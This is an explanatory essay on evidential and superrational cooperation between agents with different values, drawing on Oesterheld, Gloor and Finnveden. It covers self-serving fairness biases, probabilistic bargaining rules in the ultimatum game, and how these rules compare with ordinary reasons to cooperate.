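Because learning takes time, it also makes sense to begin with people one already deals with. Gloor writes, "Direct acquaintance is a comparative advantage!" An agent can ask the people around her what they want and find out whether her help was useful. If agents everywhere mostly help the value systems they know, civilisations whose values would baffle a human will help one another too. Value systems that hardly anybody knows anywhere will lose out, so the procedure includes some random study.

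If human values are fragile, a helper may need to know them very accurately. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they are, so that an outcome missing a small part of them could be almost worthless. For example, a mind that knew every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one ideal experience forever. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates. He argues that a boring world full of happiness is still much better than one full of suffering, but concedes that his own values may influence this judgement.

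Oesterheld also points out that if the values of agents across the multiverse lie close together, a helper who slightly misunderstands one value system will probably still benefit the supporters of a similar one. If values form small clusters with empty space between them, the same mistake may mean that the help benefits nobody. Oesterheld suspects that many of the gaps on Earth are accidents of history. For example, few people here hold a mixture of the moral views of the Bible and the Quran, but a large enough multiverse should contain places where a single scripture combines them.

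### Helping those who can't repay

Under ordinary cooperation, an agent usually prefers to help those who can help her. Oesterheld uses variations on the donation game to show why a recipient's ability to help in return doesn't matter for superrational cooperation. In the first, six people form a circle. Each can give $5 to the next person or take $2 for herself. If they play repeatedly, one person's gift could eventually lead the person before her to give to her, but only if everyone in between responds by giving too.

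In the second variation, the participants form a long line and can help only those after them. Nobody can reward or punish the person who might help her, however often they play. But if the participants reason alike and don't know their positions, someone who gives $5 to the next person should expect that the person before her has done the same. She therefore expects to receive $5 if she gives and only $2 if she refuses.

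The argument is weaker if people know their positions. The first person has nobody before her, so she gains by taking the $2. The second person can foresee this and so has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning can continue down the line. Oesterheld suggests that people could prevent this by committing to give before they learn their positions. People far down the line might also avoid the problem by not tracing the reasoning back to its start.

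Differences in power can create a similar line. Oesterheld imagines a civilisation that meets a much weaker one and could destroy it for its resources. The weaker one can't retaliate or offer anything in return. But the stronger one doesn't know where it ranks among all civilisations, and its choice is evidence about how even more powerful ones would treat it. Differences in knowledge can have the same effect. The inhabitants of a universe with very simple physical laws might see no reason to believe in other universes, so they would cooperate only among themselves. Oesterheld would still help them, because others may know about his values while he knows nothing of theirs.

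Gloor accordingly advises an agent to help whoever gains most from her resources, rather than a value system chosen in the hope that its supporters will return the favour. The agent should expect those best placed to help her values to do likewise, and she doesn't need to check that they do. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of answers to common objections, contrasts this with acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other's decisions. Parties to such a trade usually want to verify that the other side cooperates.

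Oesterheld excludes only agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. A cooperator can safely adopt this rule because it won't exclude her even if everyone else adopts it. A narrower rule lacks this protection. If she excludes everyone too weak to repay her, for example, she has reason to expect that stronger agents will exclude her. Even looking for a rule that benefits her at the expense of other cooperators is evidence that they are doing the same. In practice, the line between cooperators and everyone else isn't sharp, because agents vary in how fully they cooperate and how strongly their choices correlate with hers.

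An agent who concentrates on familiar value systems because learning about others takes time is not following one of these narrower rules, since agents with any values face the same limit. Her rule would become self-serving if she used unfamiliarity as an excuse to ignore a group that she could easily learn about.

Some agents are impossible or very hard to help for other reasons. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who care only about members of their own species and live under different physical laws. They could not exist here, so nothing anyone does here could matter to them. He also imagines a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new mathematical knowledge. Outsiders would struggle to discover anything the mathematicians wouldn't discover themselves, so there is little point in trying to help them.

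### Comparative advantage or a shared priority

Agents who can help each other don't always gain by doing so. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a queen wants as many paperclips as possible and a king wants as many staples as possible. They rule separate universes, and each has a hundred tons of steel. If both are equally good at making either product, a ruler who uses steel to help the other loses as much as the other gains. If they also get better with practice, each should specialise, and may as well specialise in the product they want. To gain by cooperating, they would need to differ in what they do well or find a project that both value.

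An invented example compares these two ways of gaining. Alice, who has values A, can produce either 4 points for A or 6 for B. Bob, who has values B, can produce either 5 points for B or 8 for A. They can also work on a shared project, where each produces 3 points for A and 3 for B. All points are on a common scale. The table gives the results for A and B, in that order.

| Plan | Both do their part | Only Alice does | Only Bob does |
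|---|---|---|---|
| **Each works for their own values** | 4, 5 | – | – |
| **They swap** | 8, 6 | 0, 11 | 12, 0 |
| **Both join the shared project** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 | 7, 3 |
| **They swap, but Bob keeps a fifth of his time** | 6.4, 7 | 0, 11 | 10.4, 1 |

The swap produces the most in total, 14 points, because Alice is better than Bob at serving B and he is better than her at serving A. But if Bob doesn't do his part, A gets nothing from the swap, while it would still get 3 points from the shared project. If the probability that Bob does his part is *p*, Alice can expect 8*p* points for A from the swap and 3 + 3*p* from the shared project. The swap is better for A only if *p* is above 0.6.

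Bob has no reason to prefer the full swap to the shared project. B gets 6 points under either if both do their part, and less under the swap if Alice doesn't. They could fix this by having Bob spend a fifth of his time on his own values. B would then get 7 points and A 6.4, so both would do better than under the shared project. But Alice would be risking more for a gain of only 0.4, and would need to be at least 88% sure that Bob would do his part.

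If Alice and Bob can't make an agreement, each must consider how much their own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates. The swap is worthwhile for Alice if her cooperation raises that probability by more than 50 percentage points, and for Bob if his raises it by more than 83. The shared project is worthwhile if the increase is more than 33 points for Alice and 67 for Bob. So superrational agents would sometimes join the shared project but refuse the swap, even though the swap would produce more.

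Gloor tentatively reaches a similar view. He expects working on shared priorities to be less risky, especially if they benefit one's own values, and using comparative advantages to produce some of the largest gains. Which is better depends on the circumstances, so he expects agents to do a mixture of both. Agents with value systems A to D might work on one project and those with E to H on another, while those with A, F and H also share a third. Some agents would sometimes leave these projects to help a value system that few others can help. All would avoid projects that harm other participants. The overall pattern would be very complicated, but each agent could follow a simple rule.

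How often agents should swap also depends on how good they are at serving their own values. They may be more motivated and experienced in this work, and they know better what they want. But Oesterheld doubts that this usually gives them a strong comparative advantage, because people with very different aims often need the same things first, such as money and political influence. Someone who has acquired these for one purpose can use them for another. He therefore doesn't expect superrational cooperators in our present situation to devote themselves to a single goal.

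### What Oesterheld and Finnveden recommend

Oesterheld thinks we know too little about values in the multiverse to say whether superrational cooperators should support the death penalty or legal marijuana. He recommends projects that need little such knowledge. One is research into how the cooperation should work and what its participants value. Another is spreading the idea, since a person who persuades two others achieves twice as much as she would by cooperating alone, though this stops working once no one is left to persuade. He thinks the most important project may be making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory, because they will be much better at discovering what other agents want.

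Other recommendations rely on rough guesses about what agents elsewhere value. Oesterheld expects concerns such as justice, welfare and freedom to be much more widespread than loyalty to a particular country or religion. His rule of benefiting many value systems at once therefore favours projects that serve those concerns. But agents who care only about their own nation would lose, so he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

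He applies the same reasoning to persuading people to change their values. Superrational cooperators should encourage concern for people outside one's own group, attention to the consequences of actions, and respect for a variety of values, and be more reluctant to promote their own special concerns. If someone who cares unusually strongly about suffering tries to make society care more about it and less about nature, this is evidence that nature lovers elsewhere are doing the opposite. The efforts cancel out. But if a civilisation's values are far from the average among cooperators, everyone may gain from its members moving them closer to that average.

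Oesterheld also recommends promoting ordinary cooperation between other people. Suppose two groups are in a prisoner's dilemma in which they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. The total is 2 if neither cooperates, 3 if one does and 4 if both do. An outsider who weights both groups' values equally therefore has a reason to persuade either of them to cooperate, even if she doesn't care about either outcome for its own sake. She should first consider whether their cooperation would harm anyone else.

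Lukas Finnveden, who examined the practical implications in 2023, would leave most of the decisions to later generations. They will know more about other value systems and will have to decide what to do with resources beyond Earth. He thinks the main task for now is to make sure that they can decide wisely and that nobody makes rash commitments. He also warns against learning too much too early, because an agent's choice can't give her new evidence about something she already knows.

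For now, Finnveden suggests that people who mainly want to create a flourishing future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering should care more about each other's aims. He estimates that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about what people with different values will do as about what people who share his values will do. By this reasoning, he should give their values at least 10% as much weight as his own, which means a threshold of 10 or less.

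Finnveden uses the same kind of calculation to decide which of his own values to emphasise. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times as many agents share his view of suffering as share his view of a good future, but his choices correlate only half as strongly with those of the first group. The value of preventing suffering, relative to creating that future, would then increase fivefold. He says he has thought less about this implication than about the others.

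Some of his conclusions concern civilisations that humanity might never meet. If humanity died out, aliens might eventually use some of the space it would have settled. This makes preventing extinction from causes other than AI slightly less urgent, though he thinks it is unlikely to halve the value of such work. He thinks it matters more how an AI with values its makers didn't intend would treat alien civilisations. Cooperation could plausibly make work on improving that treatment 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. He is less sure whether people should also help distant AIs of this kind achieve their own aims, because human choices may be poor evidence about what such AIs will do.

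Later work challenges the assumption behind all these recommendations. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should affect the decisions of humans or early AIs. His doubt probably extends to advanced superintelligences. In the model of decision-making he sketches, agents' choices plausibly correlate much more strongly with the choices of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. An earlier post, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, also argues against changing one's priorities because of ECL, though its author says he holds his views less strongly than he states them.

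Finnveden considers a similar objection. A person's decision may be evidence mainly about people especially similar to her, and having the same values may be an important part of that similarity. But like Oesterheld, he thinks people with different values might well respond the same way to the argument for cooperating. His figure of at least 10% is a compromise between these considerations. If the true figure were 1%, the threshold would rise to 100.

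## How the rules go wrong and how to check

Even if an agent's choices correlate with those of people who have different values, the correlation depends on how she actually chooses, which may differ from how she would describe her choices. If her description is wrong, she will expect help that never comes, and she may end up with less than if she had worked alone.

### Superrationalizing

Gloor is particularly concerned that agents will think they follow one rule when a different rule guides their behaviour. He calls this *superrationalizing*, a word he first heard from Carl Shulman. In his examples, the real rule favours the agent's own values.

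He invents two value systems to illustrate it. *Straightforwardists* have priorities that most other participants share, while *Complicatedists* benefit little from the popular projects. A Straightforwardist notices that her values will do very well if everybody reasons crudely and looks for projects that benefit many value systems. So she adopts that rule, sees no need to think about the compromise in more detail, and expects everyone else to do the same. A Complicatedist worries that people like this will overlook her values. So she adopts the rule of taking special care that no value system loses, and devotes most of her effort to Supercomplicatedism, which is even more obscure than her own view. She expects others to take similar care of Complicatedism.

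Both agents treat a reason that applies only to themselves as if it applied to everyone. The Straightforwardist felt free to think crudely because crude thinking suits her, but it doesn't suit a Complicatedist, who therefore has no reason to copy her. Both habitually choose whichever rule protects their own values, so each should expect the other to do the same.

Agents who each choose the method that favours them can still gain from cooperating. In Treutlein's example, Alice and Bob had 10 and 5 units of a resource to divide between their aims. Alice does best if both set Bob's weight by equal weights, which would give her 14 points. Bob does best if both use variance normalisation, which would give him 5. Suppose each finds the method that favours them the natural one and assumes the other will too. Alice then spends half a unit on Bob's aims, and Bob spends about 3.1 units on his own.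 She gets about 11.4 points and he gets 3.5. Both do better than the 10 and 3.16 they would get without cooperating, but Alice makes only a third of the gain she expected and Bob less than a fifth.

An agent should be suspicious of her choice of rule if she stopped looking as soon as she found one she liked, or if her argument for it becomes much weaker once she leaves out the facts about her own position. Social pressure can also mislead her. Gloor expects people to find excuses for joining popular projects because they tend to have high status, and some Complicatedists will join simply because disagreement makes them uncomfortable. People who enjoy being contrarian may have the opposite bias.

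To check a rule, an agent can write down her reason for it without mentioning her own values, then imagine that she holds the values the rule serves worst. "I can leave the details to others" sounds reasonable to a Straightforwardist, but she wouldn't accept it from others if she were a Complicatedist. She can also estimate what each value system would gain if everyone followed her rule. By Gloor's standard, each should gain in proportion to how common and powerful its supporters are.

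### Good acts that leave someone worse off

This estimate has to cover everyone's actions together, because acts that are each good for the compromise can still leave one party with a loss. In the earlier four-project table, the shared project gave 7 points to A, 6 to B and 1 to C. A's favourite gave A 10 and took 4 from C, and B's speciality gave B 9. Suppose there are three agents, one for each value system, and C's supporter can produce 10 points for C working alone.

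| What the three agents do | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each works for her own values** | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| **All choose the shared project** | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| **A's and B's supporters choose the shared project, C's works for C** | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| **A's and B's supporters choose the shared project, C's helps someone more obscure** | 14 | 12 | 2 |

If they work alone, C gets 10 − 4 = 6 points. If they all choose the shared project, A and B get about twice as much as before and C gets half as much. Yet with the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each agent raises the weighted sum by switching. A's supporter raises it from 4.2 to 5.5, B's from 2.7 to 5.5 and C's from 2 to 5.5. An agent who judged these decisions one at a time would therefore approve all three.

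The third row shows that C doesn't have to lose. If C's supporter keeps working for C, everybody does better than they would alone. With the original weights, the compromise would require her to join the shared project, so those weights are not fair to C in this situation. Working for C has the larger weighted sum only if C's weight is above about 0.59.

The last row shows what happens if the first two agents behave like Straightforwardists and the third like a Complicatedist. The third agent expects the others to look after rare value systems as she does. They don't, and C gets even less than it would if she had also behaved like a Straightforwardist.

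C could also gain from rare opportunities, if the agents notice them. Suppose each agent makes ten decisions, and one of the ten includes an opportunity to produce 20 points for C and 1 for A. Without cooperation, only C's supporter would take it, and C would get 70 points. If all three agents choose the shared project nine times and take the opportunity once, C gets 87. But if one of them misses her opportunity and chooses the shared project all ten times, C gets 68, slightly less than without cooperation. A and B gain a great deal in either case (A gets 192 or 198 points instead of 101), so their supporters are unlikely to notice anything is wrong.

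Gloor describes a Complicatedist who makes this mistake with good intentions. She works on a popular project that does nothing for her own values, reasoning that if she is diligent enough to support the common good, others will be diligent enough to help her when they are in the best position to do so. Gloor considers this sound in theory, but if the Complicatedist puts all her effort into the popular project and never investigates whether she could help a rare value system herself, she isn't being as diligent as she needs others to be. People who benefit from the project have even less reason than she does to look beyond it.

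One sign of this failure is that the same value systems gain from every decision anyone can remember. A group can check by adding up a year's results for each value system and comparing the total with a rough estimate of what its supporters would have achieved alone. An agent working alone can ask when she last looked for an opportunity of this kind. If she never looks, she should assume that others don't look on her behalf either.

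### Half-hearted help and hollow commitments

An agent may choose a good rule and then follow it badly. In ordinary cooperation, others can reward only the help they notice, so an agent can benefit from appearing helpful. Oesterheld mentions governments that publicize international agreements heavily even when they achieve little. Someone used to this may bring the same habits to superrational cooperation. She may talk at length about other people's values without trying hard to serve them, or spend her time working out how others might cheat. But agents in distant regions can't see her, so she can't impress them. If she makes little real effort, that is evidence that agents like her make little effort too.

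Careless help is also wasteful because the helper usually makes the full sacrifice anyway. Suppose an agent gives up 3 points on work that would provide 9 for others if she did it well. If everyone in her position does the work well, each gains 6 points overall, but if they all do it so badly that it provides only 3, they gain nothing. An agent who helps only when she expects to provide ten times what she gives up has more room for error, since nine tenths of the benefit could disappear before she made a loss.

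A typical sign that a rule is going wrong is that the agent knows how many hours she spent on other people's values but not what changed for those people. If she can reach the people she meant to help, she can ask them what changed. Otherwise, she can ask herself whether she would have done the work the same way if nobody could ever find out, and whether she would have accepted equally weak evidence for a project of her own.

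Commitments to randomise can fail without anyone noticing. In Gloor's practical procedure, an agent might commit to a 2% chance of studying a rare value system. This is easy to promise because most agents will never have to follow through. Those who do could face months of unfamiliar work and lose some standing among friends. Gloor warns against commitments that an agent wouldn't honour if a die came up six five times in a row, a 1 in 7,776 chance.

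If half of a hundred agents would back out, the chance that none of them studies the rare value system rises from 13% to 36%. The result may be worse if they all reason alike, because an agent who would back out should expect the others to back out too. Nobody then studies the value system, although every agent believes she has done her part.

She will probably never draw the unwelcome result, so she can't rely on experience to reveal the problem. She can pretend that she has just drawn it and plan her first week of work. If she starts looking for reasons to draw again, she isn't really committed. She could then choose something smaller that she would actually do, such as Gloor's suggestion of spending an hour on a randomly chosen value system, which would also test her every month. Having someone else make the draw would prevent her from quietly repeating it.

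### How one's position affects judgements of fairness

Several of these checks depend on the agent's own judgement of what is fair. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues, 1993) began a series of experiments on how people's judgements change with the side they are on. The experimenters paired up students and randomly assigned them to opposite sides of a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that they had the same information. Before trying to agree on a payment, each wrote down what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge who had read the same material had awarded.

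According to Spamann's (2024) summary, after half an hour of preparation the students tended to overestimate the strength of their own case, and this led to negotiations that ended without a settlement. Because the students were assigned their sides at random, they can't have been biased simply because they chose the side they already found convincing. Practising lawyers, whose predictions are also biased towards their own side, may have chosen it for that reason.

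A later experiment, reviewed in Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), varied when the students learned which side they were on. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the testimony, 72% reached a settlement, compared with 94% of those who learned them afterwards. All the students knew their roles by the time they negotiated, so the difference must have arisen while they were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate information selectively. A student who already knows that she represents the motorcyclist gives more weight to the testimony in his favour, and then thinks any neutral person would recommend a generous payment.

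This supports choosing a rule before knowing whom it favours, as the two agents with the cake machine would have done by fixing their weights before they learned the flavour. It also suggests that the order in which an agent learns things matters, even if she eventually learns them all. If she works out how a rule would treat her own values before considering the arguments for it, she will probably read those arguments with a bias.

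A person can't forget her values, but she can choose her rule and its exceptions before she lists the projects open to her. A colleague could also describe the options with the value systems labelled X, Y and Z, though she can often guess which one is hers.

Another remedy works even for people who know their position. In one experiment, some of the students wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. Spamann reports that this eliminated both the bias and the failures to settle that the bias caused. Of the pairs who did the exercise, 96% settled, compared with 65% of those who didn't. An agent could likewise write down the best reasons for thinking that her rule gives her own values too much weight.

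The size of the bias between value systems is harder to estimate. The students had held their positions for less than an hour and had little reason to care about them, whereas people may hold moral views for a lifetime. The predictions in the lawsuit could also be compared with a judge's award, but there is no such standard for the right weights in a compromise. Still, Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of real wage negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found the same bias in judgements of fairness.

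A theoretical paper, *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, adds that knowing about one's bias may be enough to avoid a breakdown. In its model, the two sides would get different amounts if they failed to agree, and this difference biases their ideas of what is fair. When one side makes a single offer that the other must accept or refuse, negotiations break down only because some of the people making offers don't know they are biased. They offer what seems fair to them, and the other side finds it insulting and refuses.

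### Partners with a different idea of fairness

People may disagree about what is fair even if neither is biased. Economists study such disagreements with the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused an offer of 30% of the sum, and in which attitudes to fairness differed between groups.

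An agent who refuses every offer below what she considers fair will get nothing from a partner whose idea of a fair offer is a cent lower. But if she accepts everything, her partners have no reason to offer her more than a cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle way in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma four times. They get 12 points each if both always cooperate and 8 each if neither ever does. One player announces that he will defect in one round and cooperate in the other three, provided that his partner always cooperates. This would give her 9 points and him 14.

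Accepting would earn her a point more than mutual defection. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can predict her behaviour will make her the same offer. But suppose the other player sincerely believes that 11 for her and 13 for him is fair, while she thinks 12 each is fair. They could settle for 10 for her and 11 for him. He then gets less than the 12 he would have got by accepting her idea of fairness, and she gets less than the 11 he wanted to give her, so neither has gained by insisting on their own idea. Both still get more than 8. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

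In a reply, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each player the amount the other player considers fair for them. In this example, she would get 11 and he would get 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. A commenter objected that the other player would get 12 however little he thought she deserved. He would have no reason to be generous, and if he disliked her even slightly, he could reduce her share without losing anything himself. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, he always loses something by claiming more.

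Yudkowsky later turned the idea into a rule for single offers, in which the agent randomly rejects some unfair offers to reduce the other side's expected gain. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, explains it with the ultimatum game. Suppose there is $10 to divide and the agent considers $5 each fair, but the other side wants to keep $6. She accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The other side can then expect just under $6 × 5/6 = $5, slightly less than from a fair offer. In general, if the fair share is F and the other side wants to keep a larger amount, k, she accepts with a probability just below F/k.

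| The other side keeps | She accepts with a probability just below | She gets on average | The two lose on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$5 (fair)** | Accepts for certain | $5.00 | $0 |
| **$6** | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| **$7** | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| **$8** | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| **$9** | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The last column shows how much money the rule wastes on average. When the two sides disagree by a dollar, it wastes a sixth of the money. Refusing every unfair offer would waste all of it. Samin also compares the rule with a reader's suggestion to accept a share of 40% with 40% probability, a share of 10% with 10% probability, and so on. That rule would also make a fair offer the most profitable one, but she would accept an offer of $4 less than half as often.

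Some waste may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum game*, an encyclopedia-style article, Yudkowsky proposed his rule for single offers in response to an earlier proof by Armstrong. Armstrong had shown that no bargaining method can both avoid all waste and give people no incentive to lie about their utility functions.

The article also compares Yudkowsky's rule with how people behave. In one set of experiments with $10, people accepted an offer of $4 79% of the time, close to the rule's 83%. But they accepted $3 only 45% of the time and $2 only 27%, so they punished very unfair offers more harshly than the rule requires. The article suggests this may make sense if some people are pushovers. Someone who makes a low offer might be hoping to meet one, and it then takes a harsher response to make low offers unprofitable.

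The loss can be much larger when a refusal does serious damage. Samin applies the rule to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and lose 100 points each if neither swerves. If one driver commits to going straight, he gets 5 points when the other swerves, but his fair share would be 2. The rule therefore has her swerve with a probability of about 97%. This leaves a 3% chance of a crash, which few real drivers would accept.

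Critics have found several ways around the rule. If the proposer can make a second offer after the responder refuses, he can start by asking for $9. She accepts about half the time, and when she refuses, he offers a fair split, so on average he gets about $7 and she gets about $3. She could announce that she will ignore later offers, but he may have an honest reason to make one, such as learning that his alternative is worse than he thought. Samin suggests refusing every offer until he makes his final one, and only then leaving the decision to chance. A reader points out that she often can't tell whether a better offer reflects new information or is just a tactic.

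Another difficulty is that both sides can make commitments. She wants to be known for a policy that he has to adapt to, and he has the same reason to commit to a demand and make her adapt. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the rule doesn't settle who adapts to whom, and *Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory. The rule also requires her to know what the other side stands to gain. In a complicated negotiation, the two sides' ideas of fairness may differ so much that she would refuse almost every offer.

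At least one person has tried this at work. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the head of a risk team at a financial technology company describes telling their boss, before an annual performance review, the probability that they would stay after each possible rating. They would certainly stay after the top rating, but the probability would fall to 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll and turned down an offer to make the result verifiable. A commenter warned that in most workplaces, an employee who did this would lose colleagues' trust. The case also shows how hard it is for the other side to know whether someone would really have followed the die.

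Agents who can't agree on what is fair can also try to make failed bargaining less harmful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two parties who bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if they fail, they will accept the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't need a shared idea of fairness, because both prefer the simulated war to a real one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate. Each is then guaranteed at least what she would get from the efficient deal that is worst for her, where a deal is efficient if no player could do better without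 another doing worse.

This guarantee is valuable when failing to agree would be worse than any deal, as when it would lead to war. It doesn't help in the ultimatum game, because giving the other side all $10 also wastes nothing. It also depends on the players being able to inspect how the others decide, which people can do only imperfectly. Two charities that disagree about how to divide a joint budget could still use a simpler version. They could agree in advance that if talks fail, the money will go to a project they both like instead of going unused.

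## How the rules compare with ordinary reasons to cooperate

An agent doesn't need to believe anything about correlated choices or distant universes to follow the mildest rule, which is to help others when she gives up little by doing so. Tomasik offers eight ordinary reasons to follow it. He calls them weak arguments, so his case rests on their number. Most depend on somebody noticing the help.

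### Tomasik's reasons

The first ordinary reason to cooperate is that most relationships continue. At the altruism fair, a club that leaves the organising to its rival gains 10 points that year (20 instead of 10). If the rival then refuses to organise ever again, the club loses 2.5 points at every later fair (7.5 instead of 10). When the chance of another fair is always 80%, the clubs can expect four more, so the loss cancels the gain. At 90% they can expect nine more, and cheating loses the club 12.5 points overall. At 50% they can expect only one more, and cheating gains the club 7.5 points overall. This reason also fails if both clubs know which fair will be the last. Neither club then has anything to lose by cheating at that fair, so both have less reason to cooperate at the one before.

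Gratitude fills part of this gap. People often feel indebted to those who have helped them even when they have nothing further to gain, so a helper can expect some return even from a last encounter. Tomasik regards such emotions as a way to make believable commitments. They don't protect against people who habitually exploit others, and he advises against helping such people at all.

Reputation also gives agents a reason to cooperate, since someone known for treating other value systems fairly will find it easier to get help from strangers. This reason can be strong for a public organisation, but it doesn't apply when nobody hears about the help it gives.

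Tomasik also appeals to norms, arguing that each betrayal slightly weakens everyone's expectation that people will respect values they don't share. His example of a norm's power is the Nonproliferation Treaty, which scores of formerly reluctant states joined in the 1980s and 1990s, when giving up nuclear weapons had come to be seen as the right thing for a state to do. He also favors cooperation because tolerance between groups makes international peace more likely. He admits that one person's contribution to peace is minuscule, but argues that the stakes are large enough for it to matter.

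He adds that the rule strikes most people as common sense and that children learn it in kindergarten. This is only indirect evidence that following it benefits the individual, because parents and teachers might promote a rule that benefits the group whether or not it benefits the child.

The last two reasons apply even when nobody is watching. A utilitarian who values satisfying people's preferences has a direct reason to avoid doing what many people consider wrong. Tomasik thinks this reason is probably too weak by itself, because animals and future generations vastly outnumber the people alive today. The other reason is moral uncertainty. An agent would have held other values if she had had different genes or a different upbringing, and new arguments might still lead her to adopt them. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that she would accept another group's values after ideal reflection,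 she might count that group's gains at 5% of her own, which amounts to a threshold of 20. This reason disappears if she is certain the other group is wrong.

### Considerateness and integrity

Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argue in *Considering Considerateness* (2017) that reputation and norms matter most to people who belong to a close community. They call someone considerate if, in personal dealings, she is notably guided by how others would like her to treat them. Being considerate usually has small direct effects, since a friendly word only briefly improves somebody's mood, but the indirect effects can be much larger. If a member of a community is dishonest, the others will trust her less, may trust one another less, and will have to put more effort into protecting themselves. Outsiders may think worse of the whole group. She can't easily escape her bad reputation, because leaving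 would mean giving up the community that makes her work effective.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that communities trying to do good should be considerably more considerate than common sense requires. They call their analysis cursory and don't estimate how large the indirect effects are. The benefits of building trust come later, so it is worth less to a group that thinks it will do nearly all its important work in the next few years.

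Ordinary reasons to cooperate allow exceptions. Answering every frivolous request or accommodating unreasonable demands encourages people to make more of them. If somebody behaves badly, a member may reasonably withdraw her friendliness and cooperation, preferably explaining why. But she should remain honest, because everyone else will treat her honesty as a sign of how she behaves in general.

Considerateness covers less than the cooperation rules do. The Emacs club could be friendly and completely honest with the Vi club and still spend all its time on its own booth.

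Christiano (2016), in *Integrity for consequentialists*, proposes a broader way of making decisions. He compares the consequences of his options as usual, but pretends that choosing an option would make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. When he considers revealing a friend's secret, for example, he counts the loss he would have suffered if the friend had foreseen this and never confided in him. His choice can't change what his friend believed, but people do form expectations about him from his past behaviour, his reputation, the behaviour of similar people and their impressions of his character. He thinks that together these affect his decision about as much as if people could see what he would do.

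If a partner punishes bad behaviour more harshly when it is harder to detect, an agent has a reason to behave well even when discovery is unlikely. Suppose she would notice bad behaviour half the time and respond with a penalty of 10 points. The expected penalty is 5. If she would notice it only 5% of the time, she needs a penalty of 100 to deter him equally well. Christiano thinks people do react more strongly to cheating that was unlikely to come to light, partly because they consider it better evidence of someone's real character. He offers no data on how far this is true.

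*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* raises a problem for this approach, which is that people may distrust someone who values integrity only for its benefits. They find it easier to trust a person who abhors lying than one who merely wants to avoid a reputation as a liar. If so, an agent who helps other value systems only because it benefits from doing so may get less in return than one who sincerely respects them.

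Christiano's method relies partly on reasons that go beyond the ordinary ones for cooperating. Two of these are that other people can partly predict how he thinks and that his decisions correlate with those of similar people. He says these count for him only because he rejects causal decision theory, the view that a choice should be judged by its effects alone. A reader who accepts that view can still use the method, but will have less reason to behave well when nobody could find out.

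### Where the two kinds of cooperation give different advice

Ordinary and superrational reasons to cooperate lead to the same actions in most everyday cases. They can lead to different actions when an agent's help has no useful effect on how others treat her.

| Case | Ordinary cooperation | Superrational cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Help given in secret** | Much weaker reason to help, but cheating is still risky | Same reason to help as in public |
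| **Beneficiaries who can't repay** | Help them mainly if third parties will notice or respond | Help them if they cooperate superrationally |
| **A partner who defects** | Stop helping until he cooperates again | His refusal to repay doesn't matter in itself |
| **How much to give** | As much as repayment, reputation and norms are likely to return | As much as the correlation justifies, up to the full benefit to others |
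| **Visible gestures or real effort** | Visible help earns more, even if it achieves less | Only real effort counts |

Secrecy matters less in practice than the first row suggests. Tomasik thinks an agent shouldn't "trash" other value systems even when no one will find out, because one slip could ruin her reputation and her attitude may show in ways she doesn't notice. He thinks it is best to be someone who really wants to help. He admits that this involves a little faith, but points out that almost every culture has something like the Golden Rule, which would be odd if following it led to failure. He treats the prohibition on trashing other value systems as weaker than the one against lying, because almost anything an agent does will set back somebody's values. He adds that if she decides to work against another group, she shouldn't go out of her way to hide it.

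These arguments mainly give her reasons not to cheat. They give her much less reason to do anonymous favours, because no one will blame her for not doing a favour nobody expected. A superrational agent has the same reason to do an anonymous favour as a public one.

The second row covers agents who are too weak or too far away to respond. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* states the principle as benefiting the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours. The principle doesn't depend on whether those people can do anything for us.

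However, superrationality leaves out some beings most people want to protect. Oesterheld imagines Alice, who reasons only about effects and would defect even against an exact copy of herself. Nobody has a superrational reason to help Alice, young children or nearly all animals for their own sake. Ordinary cooperation doesn't protect animals either, since they can seldom reward or punish anyone. Animals benefit from either kind of cooperation only if a participant cares about them. Oesterheld does care about them and about Alice, but he distinguishes caring from cooperating, just as an egoist in 16th-century Spain would have behaved like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment while remaining an egoist.

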